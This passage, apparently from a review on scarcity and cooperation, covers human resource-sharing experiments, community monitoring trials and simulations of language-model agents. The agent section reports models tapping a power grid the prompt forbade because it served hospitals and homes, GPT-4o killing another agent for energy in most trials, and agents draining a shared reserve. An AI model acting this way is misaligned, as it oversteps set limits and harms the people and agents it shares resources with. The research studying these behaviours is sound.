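Pfaff, Vélez and colleagues (2015), in *Framed field experiment on resource scarcity & extraction*, tested whether scarcity has lasting effects. They recruited 320 people in a dry part of Colombia, most of them agricultural workers, and arranged them in groups of five along an imaginary canal. Player A took as much water as they liked, then B chose from what was left, and so on down to E. Half the groups had 20 units per round for four rounds, then 60, then 100, and the other half had the same amounts in reverse order. Every unit was worth the same amount of money, and the water available in one round did not depend on what players had taken before.

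When water was short, player A took fewer units but a larger share. In groups that started with 100 units, A's share was about 13 percentage points higher once the supply had fallen to 20. Whether this looks like restraint or selfishness depends on whether one measures units or shares.

The order of the supplies also mattered. When the canal held 100 units, player A took a share 14 percentage points larger in groups that had started with 20 units than in groups that had started with 100, and players B to D took 18 points more of the water that reached them. Experience might explain the difference, since the groups that started with 20 units had the 100 units at the end of the game, but Pfaff and colleagues found no general trend towards taking more in later rounds.

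The rounds with 60 units allow a cleaner comparison because they came in the middle for everyone. In these rounds, early scarcity raised the share that players B to D took by about 9 points. The estimate for player A was about 8 points but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Pfaff and colleagues suggest that people who have left little for others may justify this to themselves by caring less about them, but the experiment did not test this motive.

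Blanco and colleagues repeated the experiment in the field with different starting stocks, and also let the stock change within each group. Users were slow to cut back when the stock was moderate, and immediately took more when it fell to the point where they could exhaust it. In a water-sharing game in Tanzania, D'Exelle and colleagues found that upstream users took more on average under scarcity, but an equal split remained the most common choice. A rise in the average can therefore come from a minority of users. The poorer participants in Tanzania were the most likely to respond selfishly.

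### Villages with too little water for their land

Scarcity lasts for minutes in these games, but Nie and Yang (2018), in *Resource Scarcity and Cooperation*, studied Chinese farmers who had lived with it for decades. In 1966, villages in an irrigation district of Minle County, in the dry northwest, reported how much irrigated land they had. The authorities used these reports to set each village's water quota and its share of the work on a new reservoir and canals. A village that reported less land had less building to do, but also received less water from then on. Across the 26 villages studied, the ratio of farmland to quota ranged from 1 to about 2 and averaged 1.38.

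Nie and Yang selected 12 men from each village, 312 in all, and had them play a game unrelated to water. The men played in groups of three. Each man received 10 yuan per round and chose how much to put into a shared account. Every yuan in the account paid half a yuan to each member, so for each yuan a man contributed, he lost half a yuan and the group as a whole gained half a yuan.

Men from drier villages contributed more. A one-standard-deviation increase in scarcity (0.28 in the ratio) raised contributions by an average of 0.42 yuan (about 7%) over five rounds, and by 0.54 yuan (about 9%) in the first round. Farmers in drier villages also reported better small canals and scored higher on an index of irrigation habits, such as keeping rubbish out of the water and agreeing on crops with neighbours. All five habits were more common where water was scarcer, but only two of the differences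 were clear once the researchers allowed for the small number of villages.

Upbringing probably does not explain the result. The parents' generation of the men in the study had chosen the quotas, and cooperative parents may have raised cooperative children. But cooperative villages would presumably have volunteered for more building work and received more water, which would make the water-rich villages the more cooperative ones today.

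Nie and Yang argue that shared work on canals is worth more when water is short, because the water saved by a repair adds to the harvest only if the village needs it. In their account, people in dry villages do more of this work, come to expect it of each other, and carry the habit into other situations. The farmers could not make up a shortage by taking another village's water, because quotas were fixed and sluices on the main canal controlled the flow. Using water in one year also did not reduce the next year's supply. Scarcity therefore gave farmers a reason to maintain the canals without tempting them to deplete a shared stock.

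### Large and small pools, with and without a vote

Abundance can also make people less cooperative. *Does the Paradox of Plenty Exist?* (Leibbrandt and Lynham, 2017) reports an experiment in which 258 people, in groups of three, shared a pool of either $20 or $100 that did not regrow. Each member could ask for any part of the pool. After each round, up to a fifth of the original pool moved from what was left into a protected account, where it gained 50%. A member who took a dollar got the whole dollar, while a dollar left in the pool could pay each of the three members 50 cents.

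In the first round, people asked for 37% of the small pool on average and 68% of the large one. The proportion who asked for everything was 26% with the small pool and 58% with the large one. In other sessions, groups first voted on how much of the pool to protect, and the median vote applied. The pattern then reversed, and people with the large pool started by taking half as much of their pool as people with the small pool took of theirs. Those with the small pool were 3.2 times as likely to vote for no protection.

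Each member gets a third of the pool if the group takes everything at once, and one and a half times that amount if it takes nothing. The table uses average earnings, minus the $5 that everyone received for attending, to show how much of this possible gain the groups achieved.

| Pool | Without a vote | With a vote |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 14% | 64% |
| $100 | 3% | 80% |

Leibbrandt and Lynham report that the vote multiplied growth by 26.8 in the large pool and 4.4 in the small one. The large-pool figure is so high partly because groups there gained almost nothing without a vote. The vote clearly helped in both pools, and its effect was several times greater than the effect of pool size.

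The larger pool also put more money at stake. People in the $20 groups had no unmet needs, but they had less to gain by taking more for themselves. The experiment may therefore be better evidence of how people respond to temptation than of how they behave when they lack something they need.

Puzon and Willinger found a similar result in *Can Common Ownership Prevent the Tragedy of the Commons?*, which compared scarce and abundant starting resources. Groups with an abundant resource did more rent-seeking, competing for a larger share without producing anything. Democratic institutions sharply reduced this tendency. Voting led to more protection than the other institutions in the experiment, but only the highest level of protection significantly reduced rent-seeking.

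### Is cooperation highest when scarcity is moderate?

Cooperation might peak between plenty and severe shortage. When a resource is plentiful, people gain little by organising. When almost nothing is left, no rule can give everyone enough, and users who expect a collapse have little reason to wait. Pfaff and colleagues attribute to Ostrom a similar prediction that people take less as some scarcity appears, but may take more as it becomes severe. The experiment by Blanco and colleagues fits the second half of this prediction, but the one by Osés-Eraso and colleagues does not, since students took least from the smallest pool.

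There is little field evidence that cooperation peaks at intermediate levels of scarcity. Nie and Yang cite irrigation research by Pranab Bardhan, Eduardo Araral and others as grounds for expecting collective work to rise steadily as water becomes scarcer. Their model assumes that scarcity makes shared work more productive, at least within a moderate range. They describe water in Minle as moderately scarce because irrigated farming there is still very active. Their main analysis fits a straight line to the village data, so it could not reveal a peak within this range, and the data include no cases of severe scarcity, where cooperation might break down.

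*Community natural resource management*, a study of village woodlots in Tigray, northern Ethiopia, offers more direct support, suggesting that collective management may work better in communities with intermediate population density. But density is only a rough measure of demand for wood, and it may also affect how well people know each other and what other work they can find. A convincing test would need to compare similar communities across the full range from plenty to severe shortage.

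### Why the results conflict

The main comparisons differ in how the shortage arose, what rules the users had, and what the researchers measured.

| Study | Source of the shortage | Rules | What happened under scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osés-Eraso and colleagues | small starting pool | none | people took less, but as many groups failed |
| Osés-Eraso and colleagues | users' own taking | none | people took more after each loss |
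| Gatiso and colleagues | less abundant forest | elections or sanctions in some groups | people cooperated less |
| Suri and colleagues | loss of outside income | none | people cut more trees |
| Pfaff and colleagues | less water in the canal | none | upstream users took fewer units but a larger share |
| Leibbrandt and Lynham | smaller pool | none | people took a smaller share |
| Leibbrandt and Lynham | smaller pool | vote on protection | people took a larger share |
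| Nie and Yang | low quota since the 1960s | fixed village quotas | people contributed more |

The evidence is mixed for one possible explanation, that people react badly to a sudden shortage but adapt to a long-standing one. The Ethiopian farmers who lost their income and the Chinese farmers with low quotas fit this pattern. But Prediger and colleagues, cited by Nie and Yang, found that long exposure to scarcity made herders in Namibia more antisocial. Sudden shocks also don't always reduce cooperation. In a fishing game by Schill and Rocha, described by Suri and colleagues, a shock depended on whether the stock crossed an uncertain threshold, and this uncertainty could increase cooperation. Whether users can prevent a shock by taking less may matter more than how suddenly it comes.

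The distinction between imposed scarcity and depletion has better support. The students took less from a poor pool but took more after their own group had caused losses. Osés-Eraso and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Rutte and colleagues, in which people responded more to whether supplies were scarce or abundant when the environment was the cause than when other people were. One likely reason is that users can infer from depletion, but not from a drought, that others are not holding back. But this distinction cannot explain why the Ethiopian forest users cooperated less, because the researchers had imposed the scarcity there too.

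Studies of imposed scarcity may also disagree because some reduce the stock and others slow its regrowth. Fischer and colleagues ran an experiment in which successive generations of players used the same resource. According to Pfaff and colleagues, players took less when the resource regrew faster. According to Osés-Eraso and colleagues, stock size was unrelated to how much players took.

Institutions have the clearest effect, since Leibbrandt and Lynham assigned both the vote and the pool size at random. A good institution can raise cooperation at every level of supply, but it does not determine whether scarcity raises or lowers cooperation. Among groups with a vote, those with a small pool achieved less of the possible gain than those with a large one, while under the Chinese quotas, drier villages cooperated more.

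Selection could mislead field researchers, because groups that failed may be gone. Suppose, for example, that a region has 100 wet villages and 100 dry ones, and half of each kind are cooperative. If 30 of the uncooperative dry villages give up farming, a later survey will find that 50% of wet villages and 71% of the remaining dry ones are cooperative, even though scarcity has made nobody more cooperative. This problem is probably small in Minle, because the farmland of the villages in the study has not changed since 1981, China's household registration system discourages moving, and only four of the 312 men were born elsewhere. Selection cannot explain why the experiments disagree, since their designers observed every group from the start and recorded the collapses.

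None of these explanations alone accounts for all the results. It may help to distinguish two kinds of cooperation, contributing work and taking less. Scarcity makes work on a canal more valuable, so it can encourage people to contribute, especially when quotas prevent them from taking each other's water. Taking less, such as by leaving a tree standing, is harder when a family is short of money. A water shortage could therefore lead villagers to clean their canals more diligently but also to take water out of turn more often. Researchers could test this by measuring both kinds of behaviour in the same villages in wet and dry years.

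## Language-model agents when demand exceeds regrowth

In the energy-reserve experiment of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, language-model agents could add electricity to a shared reserve, switch off appliances, or keep drawing whatever they needed. In the main comparison, only the regrowth rate differed between conditions.

### Four households, one reserve

Each run lasts 24 rounds and has four copies of the same model, each managing one household. By day, a household has 7.25 kWh of surplus electricity, which it can store in its own battery or add to a shared reserve. At night it needs 10 kWh, but it can reduce this by up to 3 kWh by switching things off. Its battery covers as much of the remaining need as possible, and the household can request the rest from the reserve. If the reserve cannot meet all four requests, each household gets the same fraction of its request and buys the rest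 from the grid at a high price. Heavy use also wears out the reserve and lowers its capacity.

The researchers told each agent to keep its own household supplied for as long as the run lasted. They explained that draining the reserve would reduce its future capacity for everyone, but did not ask the agents to preserve it or cooperate. The agents could not communicate, and they did not know when the run would end or what the others had taken. Before each decision, an agent received the current state of its household and the reserve, including the expected inflow, but no record of earlier rounds.

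The researchers measured depletion by the reserve gap, which is the average shortfall below the half-full level, where regrowth peaks:

$$R_{\text{gap}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\max(0,\; S_{\text{MSY},t} - S_t)}{S_{\text{MSY},t}}$$

Here $S_t$ is the stock at the end of round t and $S_{\text{MSY},t}$ is half the current capacity. Rounds that end at or above half full count as zero. A reserve that stays half full for 12 rounds and is empty for the other 12 therefore has a gap of 0.5.

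The table shows the average gap over ten runs for each demand-to-yield ratio, which is the households' total demand divided by the most the reserve can regrow in a round.

| Model | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 |

For each model, every run at a ratio of 1.1 had a larger gap than every run at 1.0. At 1.2, 29 of the 30 runs emptied or nearly emptied the reserve, on average in round 14 with Grok, round 17 with Gemini and round 20 with GPT. At 0.8 and 1.0, the households can draw everything they need and still keep the reserve about half full, so the zeros at those ratios are not evidence of restraint.

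At a ratio of 1.2, each model's households bought at least 93% of their grid electricity in the second half of the run. Once the Grok households' reserve was empty, they were short 11 kWh a round for about ten rounds, yet they bought only 28 kWh from the grid in the whole run. They must therefore have switched off more than 70 kWh of demand in those rounds. Switching off about 44 kWh, spread evenly over all 24 rounds, would have kept the reserve roughly half full.

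### Impatient, or not planning at all?

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues computed two benchmarks to test whether the households could have avoided this. Both assign a cost of 1 to each kilowatt-hour drawn from the grid and 0.5 to each kilowatt-hour switched off. In the social-planner benchmark, a planner picks one rule for all four households to minimise their total cost. The open-access benchmark is the earlier calculation for selfish optimisers, in which each household considers only its own cost.

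A rough calculation shows why a planner would preserve the reserve at a ratio of 1.2. At half full, the reserve regrows 1.83 kWh less than the households need, so each household has to switch off 0.46 kWh a round, at a cost of 0.23. Once the reserve is empty, each household lacks 2.75 kWh a round, which costs 1.38 even if it switches off that whole amount. Households that save nothing have about 13 rounds before this happens. If γ is the weight on the next round relative to the present one, saving is cheaper when

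$$\gamma^{13} \times 1.38 > 0.23$$

which holds for γ above about 0.87. A household that considers only its own cost needs more patience, because the other three share the benefit of whatever it saves. In the open-access benchmark, a γ of 0.94 is enough to preserve the reserve at both scarce ratios. The planner preserves it even with a γ of 0.90.

The models' gaps match those of open-access households with a γ between 0.90 and 0.92, so Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues describe the agents as behaving like impatient optimisers. They add that this comparison describes the outcome and does not measure how the models value the future.

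Grok's results fit a simpler explanation at least as well, namely that a household stores all its surplus, switches nothing off and requests everything it still lacks. Under this rule, the experiment's equations give the gaps in the third column below. The last row is an extra condition in which the reserve regrows almost as fast as in the abundant case (r = 0.90), but the households need 16.2 kWh a round, which keeps the ratio at 1.2.

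| Condition | Grok-4.3 | Households that never save | Open access, γ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio 1.1 | 0.355 | 0.36 | 0.356 |
| Ratio 1.2 | 0.576 | 0.58 | 0.582 |
| Ratio 1.2, fast regrowth | 0.717 | 0.72 | 0.193 |

The impatient optimisers do no better than households that never save in the first two rows, so those rows don't distinguish the two. With fast regrowth the two differ widely, and Grok matches the households that never save. The Grok agents seem to have requested whatever they lacked, regardless of supply, until the reserve was empty. GPT and Gemini held back somewhat in the main conditions, but they also had gaps of 0.63 with fast regrowth, far above the impatient optimisers' 0.193.

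Depletion does not require a resource to recover slowly. It was even worse in the fast-regrowth condition, which was meant to test this, because a reserve of the same size had to cover a larger shortfall, 2.7 kWh a round at the start instead of 1.83.

At a ratio of 1.2, more reasoning before each decision helped only Gemini, whose gap fell from 0.455 to 0.102. GPT's gap went from 0.394 to 0.463 and Grok's from 0.576 to 0.581, but neither change was significant. Even with the extra reasoning, all three models' average reserves fell below half full.

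The agents may also have misunderstood the reserve. Their prompt described the inflow as "more inflow when the reserve has room, none when it is full". This is true only when the reserve is more than half full. Below that level, the inflow shrinks as the reserve empties, and agents with no record of earlier rounds could not notice the decline. The planner in the benchmark uses the exact equations. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues accept that poor planning, a partial understanding of regrowth and a failure to coordinate could all produce the same result. Repeating the experiment with the full regrowth rule in the prompt would help to distinguish these explanations.

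The benchmarks consider only rules with fixed fractions for contributing, switching off and requesting, and they assume that the game never ends. But the planner's success still shows that a sustainable rule existed. All 180 runs used the same basic prompt, and each group consisted of identical models, so the runs provide no evidence on mixed groups.

### Harming others to stay alive

The households in the energy experiment could always fall back on the grid. In other simulations, an agent that runs out of energy drops out, so scarcity is more serious and agents have a stronger reason to harm others.

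In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) had four copies of a model try to survive for 13 turns. Each agent uses one unit of power per turn and needs 12.5 units to reach the end. It starts with 30, 15 or 10 units, and a shared battery holds the same amount. Only agents that start with 10 units need more, and an equal split of the battery would give each of them the missing 2.5 units. Agents can also take 10 units at a time from a city grid. According to the prompt, this is forbidden because it takes power from hospitals and homes.

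Mohammadi and Yavari tested 11 models, with ten runs at each supply level. For six of the models, the table shows how many times in total the four agents tapped the forbidden grid in an average run.

| Model | Start with 30 units | Start with 10 units |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 36.0 |
| o4-mini | 26.6 | 34.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7 | 31.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 70B | 18.0 | 21.0 |
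| GPT-4o-mini | 7.9 | 8.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Scarcity significantly changed the behaviour of five of the 11 models, and the largest changes were increases in tapping. But agents didn't need most of the taps to survive. Those that started with 30 units needed no extra power, and those that started with 10 needed only one tap each. Differences between models were much larger than the effect of supply. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never used the grid, but when supply was lowest, its agents used up the shared battery without dividing it equally, and only 45% of them survived.

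The prompt made survival each agent's primary goal. When Mohammadi and Yavari added that the agents felt guilty after tapping the grid and satisfied after giving or receiving power, Gemini's taps at the lowest supply fell from 36.0 to 8.5 and Qwen's from 31.3 to 20.8.

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) gave agents no explicit goal and placed them in a simulation based on Sugarscape, a classic model in which agents gather food on a grid. In the harshest test, two agents start side by side with 20 units of energy each, and the environment provides no more. Staying still uses one unit per step, so neither can last much longer than 20 steps without taking the other's energy. Each agent can share energy with the other or kill it and take its energy.

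GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and two Gemini models in 50%, while the other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83.3% of trials. After Masumori and Ikegami added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game", GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7%. They take the drop as a sign that its earlier attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct, but the model could equally have been sensitive to wording.

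Masumori and Ikegami do not state the number of trials. Their percentages and standard deviations are consistent with six trials per condition, so GPT-4o's attacks probably fell from five of the six trials to one. With so few trials, a difference at least that large in either direction would arise by chance about 8% of the time if the added sentence had no effect. The test also has no matching version with plentiful energy. GPT-4o shared often and attacked occasionally in a larger simulation with energy sources, but it had up to 60 agents that could reproduce, so comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of scarcity.

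### Fewer jobs

In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026), the agents are five small open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). They use energy for every piece of text they generate, and larger models use more. They gain energy by answering exam questions, which serve as jobs. An agent with no energy left stops working until another agent donates some. Hansen and colleagues compared 12 jobs per round with 6, in five runs of 30 rounds each. They also compared agents told to maximise their own energy with agents told to maximise the group's. The table shows the average number of rounds for which agents stayed active.

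| | Own energy, 12 jobs | Own energy, 6 jobs | Group energy, 12 jobs | Group energy, 6 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three smallest models (average) | 30.0 | 30.0 | 27.5 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0 | 9.2 | 19.2 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.2 | 7.2 | 10.4 | 9.8 |

Halving the number of jobs had no consistent effect. Two of the small models earned more energy per unit spent with the group goal and fewer jobs. Hansen and colleagues suggest that a shorter list may have made good jobs easier to find. The shortage was also mild, because six jobs are still enough for all five agents. The agents could not deplete the supply, because new jobs appeared every round whatever they did.

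The goal in the prompt mattered much more for donations. Agents told to maximise their own energy never donated, whether there were 12 jobs or 6. Under the group goal, the most generous agent donated in 29% of its decisions with 12 jobs and 24% with 6. With 12 jobs, most donations went to the two largest models, which used more energy than they earned. Keeping them running drained the group's energy, and donors sometimes ran out themselves.

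### Does trade peak at medium pressure?

*The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (Pasichnyk, 2026) reports that cooperation is highest under moderate scarcity. The title refers to the psychological principle that people perform best under moderate stress. Sixteen agents, all running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gathered food on a grid, where they could also trade with or attack each other. Each agent had to eat a fixed amount per turn, called its upkeep, or die. Pasichnyk varied the upkeep across six runs and kept the food supply the same.

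| Upkeep | Trades | Turns | Trades per turn | Attacks | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (first run) | 11 | 60 | 0.2 | 76 | 3 |
| 2 (second run) | 12 | 60 | 0.2 | 85 | 4 |
| 4 | 12 | 60 | 0.2 | 63 | 2 |
| 5 | 29 | 60 | 0.5 | 61 | 2 |
| 6 | 16 | 58 | 0.3 | 39 | 1 |
| 7 | 8 | 20 | 0.4 | 19 | 1 |

The peak of 29 trades, at an upkeep of 5, comes from a single run. Only the lowest upkeep has a second run. Trading fell at an upkeep of 7 largely because the agents died, which ended the game after 20 turns. Until then, they made about twice as many trades per turn as agents with an upkeep of 2.

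None of the six runs had abundant food. The grid produced 24 units a turn, while 16 agents with an upkeep of 2 need 32. The runs therefore ranged from moderate to extreme scarcity, and even the supposedly easy ones ended with three or four survivors. In one further run with an upkeep of 2, a smaller grid and agents that could reproduce and send messages, no agent attacked another. Several features of the game changed together in that run, so it is unclear which of them prevented the attacks.

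### Hundreds of agents

A larger group can deplete a resource simply because it needs more, which may have happened in the Harvest experiment with up to seven agents. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* by increasing the resource in proportion to the group. They asked language models to write strategies as computer programs, which then played against each other without further model calls. This made groups of up to 256 players practical.

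In their common-pool game, a restrained player takes half as much as a greedy one. If all n players are greedy, they empty the resource in one round. If all are restrained, they take half of it and the rest grows back to the maximum. When a fixed share x of players is restrained, the stock changes from one round to the next according to

$$S_{t+1} = \frac{x}{2}\,S_t\left(3 - x\,\frac{S_t}{k}\right)$$

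where k is the carrying capacity. When the stock is very small, the last term hardly matters, and the stock grows only if 3x/2 is above 1. The resource therefore lasts only if more than two thirds of the players are restrained, whatever the size of the group.

Willis and colleagues asked six models for strategies, some that served the group and others that exploited it. When most players used exploitative strategies, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini came close to the worst possible result in the common-pool game. The older Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B did better. Willis and colleagues conclude that, across their games, newer models tend to produce worse outcomes when users put their own gain first.

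This does not necessarily mean newer models are more selfish. Llama and Mistral wrote nearly the same strategies for both instructions, so some of their advantage came from failing to exploit others when asked to. Unlike these two, the newer models also reason before answering. The comparison cannot separate the effect of a model's age from that of its reasoning or its ability to follow instructions.

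Willis and colleagues then simulated users who copy the model and instruction of others who earned more. In a revised version of the study with three models, they ran this simulation 100 times for each game and group size. In the common-pool game, groups of four ended up with 91% of the possible gains from cooperation and groups of 64 with 15%. In the small groups, 56% of users asked for group-minded strategies, compared with 19% in the large ones. Some groups of four consist entirely of cooperators by chance, and their high earnings attract imitators, but this hardly ever happens in groups of 64.

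Bad outcomes also became more likely as the relative benefit of cooperation fell. Group size can matter even without a shared resource. City St George's, a university in London, describes a study in which AI agents' behaviour on a coordination task could change qualitatively as the group grew.

### Supply, instructions and the choice of model

Scarcity changed outcomes more reliably than it changed agents' behavior. Grok's reserve survived at a ratio of 1.0 and ran out at 1.2, although its agents apparently followed much the same rule in both cases until the reserve was empty. In Mohammadi and Yavari's simulation, six of the 11 models used the forbidden grid about as often regardless of supply. The models in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* likewise did not adjust their contributions to the risk of loss. A group of such agents can look cooperative when resources are plentiful, and only a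 test under scarcity reveals that it has no way to cut back.

Where researchers varied both supply and wording, the wording often had the larger effect. At the lowest supply, the added lines about guilt and satisfaction reduced Gemini's use of the forbidden grid by 27.5 taps, while moving from plenty to scarcity had raised it by 11.3. In the Energy Society, the stated goal determined whether agents donated at all. The energy-reserve experiment has no such comparison, so it is unclear how many of its reserves would have survived under a different prompt.

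The strongest evidence that scarcity itself harms cooperation is that some models made more forbidden taps when resources were scarce, in tests with ten runs per condition. The claims about killing and trade are based on far fewer runs. The Energy Society results come from models so small that their mistakes in choosing and solving jobs may hide any effect of scarcity.

None of these simulations included a model as strong as Claude Opus 5.5. Gemini's improvement with more reasoning suggests that stronger models might preserve the energy reserve. But Claude's agents in the Harvest orchards understood regrowth and still stopped saving apples once they expected others to take them.

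## Monitoring: who can see what is taken

The households in the energy-reserve experiment could see how full the reserve was before every decision, but they still drained it when regrowth was slowest. They could not see how much the other three households had drawn. Monitoring can show users the state of the stock or how much each of them has taken. Ostrom's fourth principle includes both, but the two kinds of information encourage restraint in different ways.

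### Counting the fish or counting the catches

If a full GovSim lake of 100 tons holds 80 tons a month later, the fishers must have caught 60 tons and left 40 to double. A fisher who caught 10 tons can work out that the other four caught 50 between them, but can't tell whether one caught 20 and the rest 10 each, or all four caught 12.5, without a record of individual catches. If the fishers are unsure how fast the fish breed, they can't be sure of the total either, because a catch of 50 tons followed by 60% growth would also leave 80 tons.

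Knowing how much of the resource is left helps mainly by correcting beliefs, since people who think a forest is endless have no reason to spare it. Knowing how much each user takes gives users a reputation to protect and lets the group penalise those who take too much. It can also reassure conditional cooperators, who hold back as long as others do.

Monitoring the resource and monitoring its users can both backfire. In an experiment by Osés-Eraso and colleagues, students took more after a round in which their group had shrunk the pool, so telling users about a decline may speed it up. A conditional cooperator who learns that the neighbours are cheating may start cheating too.

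### Trials in 747 communities

Communities that choose to monitor a resource may differ from others in many ways, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of monitoring. Slough, Rubenson and colleagues (2021) therefore coordinated randomised trials in six countries, reported in *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts*.

| Country | Resource | Main threat | Communities with monitoring | Communities without |
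|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | groundwater | drought, overuse | 80 | 40 |
| China | surface water | pollution | 80 | 80 |
| Costa Rica | groundwater | drought, overuse | 81 | 80 |
| Liberia | forest | cutting by residents | 60 | 60 |
| Peru | forest | extraction by outsiders | 39 | 37 |
| Uganda | forest | cutting by residents | 60 | 50 |

The organisers trained and paid local monitors, who reported on the resource for at least a year. Residents learned the results from fliers, posters or meetings. In five countries, at least 80% of the communities kept up the monitoring in every quarter. In Brazil far fewer did. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* links the low uptake to physical barriers and to the difficulty of coordinating leaders and residents. Unlike a felled tree, a falling water table can't be seen without an instrument.

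Across the six sites, monitoring reduced use of the resource and raised users' knowledge and satisfaction by "modest amounts". In a policy brief on the trials, Purohit adds that monitoring had no consistent effect on stewardship, meaning people's norms against damaging the resource and their willingness to help protect it. Stewardship rose in Liberia and fell in Peru.

Purohit also reports that the effects were largest where overuse was most acute. This suggests that monitoring can still work when a resource is overused, and may even work better. But the six sites also differed in their resources, threats and authorities, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of scarcity. Communities with more overuse also had more of it to cut.

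### Better informed, but cutting as much

The Liberian trial tested the effect of correcting households' beliefs, because they knew little about their forests and tended to overstate how much outside companies used them. Christensen, Hartman and Samii (2021), in *Citizen monitoring promotes informed and inclusive forest governance in Liberia*, report that chiefs in 60 communities nominated four monitors each. The monitors patrolled the forest three times over the year and presented their findings at public meetings. Households became better informed, took more part in making rules and were more willing to enforce them, but forest use and deforestation did not fall.

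Christensen and colleagues attribute this to what people wanted. Only 4% of households in the control communities had seen households in conflict over the forest in the past year, and about 30% wanted more small-scale logging, farming or commercial use. Nearly all households also valued conservation, but too few wanted less cutting, so a greater say in the rules would not reduce it. Accurate information may even have reassured some households, because they had been overestimating outsiders' activity.

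Villagers in Uganda had a clearer reason to cut back, as their forests were shrinking faster than the national average. *Can community monitoring save the commons?* (Eisenbarth, Graham and Rigterink, 2021) describes a trial in which six paid residents per village walked set paths into the forest every month, recorded cut trees, grazing animals and charcoal kilns, and presented the results on a poster at a village meeting. The information was new to many people. Before the trial, 46% of those surveyed had difficulty judging even the size of the forest.

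The monitoring had no clear effect on overall forest use. Satellite images suggest why:

| Area | Effect of monitoring on forest loss |
|---|---|
| Around the monitored paths | about half as likely, saving 450 m² per village |
| Rest of the village's forest | about 1.5 times as likely |
| Forest next to neighbouring villages | about 3 times as likely |

In the second and third areas together, villages with monitoring lost an estimated 12,600 m² more forest than villages without it, 28 times what they saved along the paths. The saving is uncertain, and much of the increase elsewhere comes from two villages with extreme losses in an adjacent area, though a smaller increase remains without them. Including the private land around people's homes brings the overall effect close to zero. The trial therefore does not prove that monitoring caused a net loss of forest, but a study limited to the monitored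 paths would have found that monitoring succeeded.

Eisenbarth and colleagues suspect that some villagers moved their cutting out of sight because they feared penalties. Villagers who had come to value the forest would have had no reason to cut elsewhere instead. People who had attended a forest meeting thought that neighbours were more likely to notice rule-breaking, and were more willing to scold or report offenders, though this could simply reflect who chooses to attend meetings. Opinions about whether breaking the rules was acceptable hardly changed, and the official rules did not change.

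### Who patrols, and who pays

Outside organisations paid the monitors in these trials, but forest users in Ethiopia have patrolled without outside pay. *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management* (Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld, 2010) compares 49 groups of them. The researchers measured each group's share of conditional cooperators with an experiment, its patrolling with a survey, and its success by the state of its forest. Groups with a larger share of conditional cooperators had managed their forests better, and patrolling was an important way these members upheld cooperation.

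The comparison is not a randomised trial, so the forest may also have influenced its users. People might patrol more where there are more good trees to protect, or cooperate more readily after years of success. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* describes a similar problem in a comparison of five Ugandan forests. The forest where Batwa people lived had less illegal harvesting, which fits the idea that local monitors help. But residents could also harvest there legally once a week, so they had less need to break the rules.

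In Liberia the programme cost about $1,200 per community a year. Christensen and colleagues consider this an upper limit on the cost per community of expanding it, because they had deliberately chosen communities far apart. Patrols of a given length cost the same whether the forest is rich or poor. Suppose a village spends $1,200 a year on patrols, which prevent the loss of a tenth of its harvest. If the forest yields $30,000 a year, the patrols save $3,000. If it yields $6,000, they save $600, half what they cost, and would have to prevent the loss of a fifth of the harvest to break even.

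Scarcity therefore makes patrols harder to afford unless it also increases the overuse that patrols can prevent or the value of each remaining tree. Relying on volunteers does not remove the problem, because patrolling is itself a social dilemma. In a village of 100 households, a volunteer does all the work of a patrol and gets about a hundredth of the benefit. Before the Ugandan trial, only 8% of villages reported that residents volunteered to monitor the forest.

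Outside money can increase monitoring a little. According to *Incentives for climate mitigation in the land use sector*, an experiment in Uganda that paid forest owners for environmental services increased patrolling by 0.15 standard deviations. Outside money matters most when the forest yields too little to fund its protection, but patrols that depend on a grant may stop when the grant ends. The six-country trials lasted little more than a year and do not show whether communities would have kept monitoring without payment.

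### Cleaning the river in public

Researchers can change what artificial agents see while keeping everything else the same. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) does this with a game called Clean Up, and *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account. Five players pick apples in an orchard. The apples grow more slowly as a nearby river fills with pollution, and stop growing if it becomes too dirty. Any player can clean the river, but can't pick apples while doing so.

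In the identifiable condition, each player had a different colour and everyone could see how much each had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other players looked alike and each player saw only their own contribution. In the experiment, which had 120 human participants, groups cleaned more and collected more apples when players were identifiable. Players also took turns at the river more often, instead of each guarding a stretch of it.

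Reinforcement-learning agents showed the same pattern, but the researchers had given them a concern for reputation. Each agent received its reward from apples plus

$$r_i = -\alpha \max(\bar{c} - c_{\text{self}},\, 0) - \beta \max(c_{\text{self}} - \bar{c},\, 0)$$

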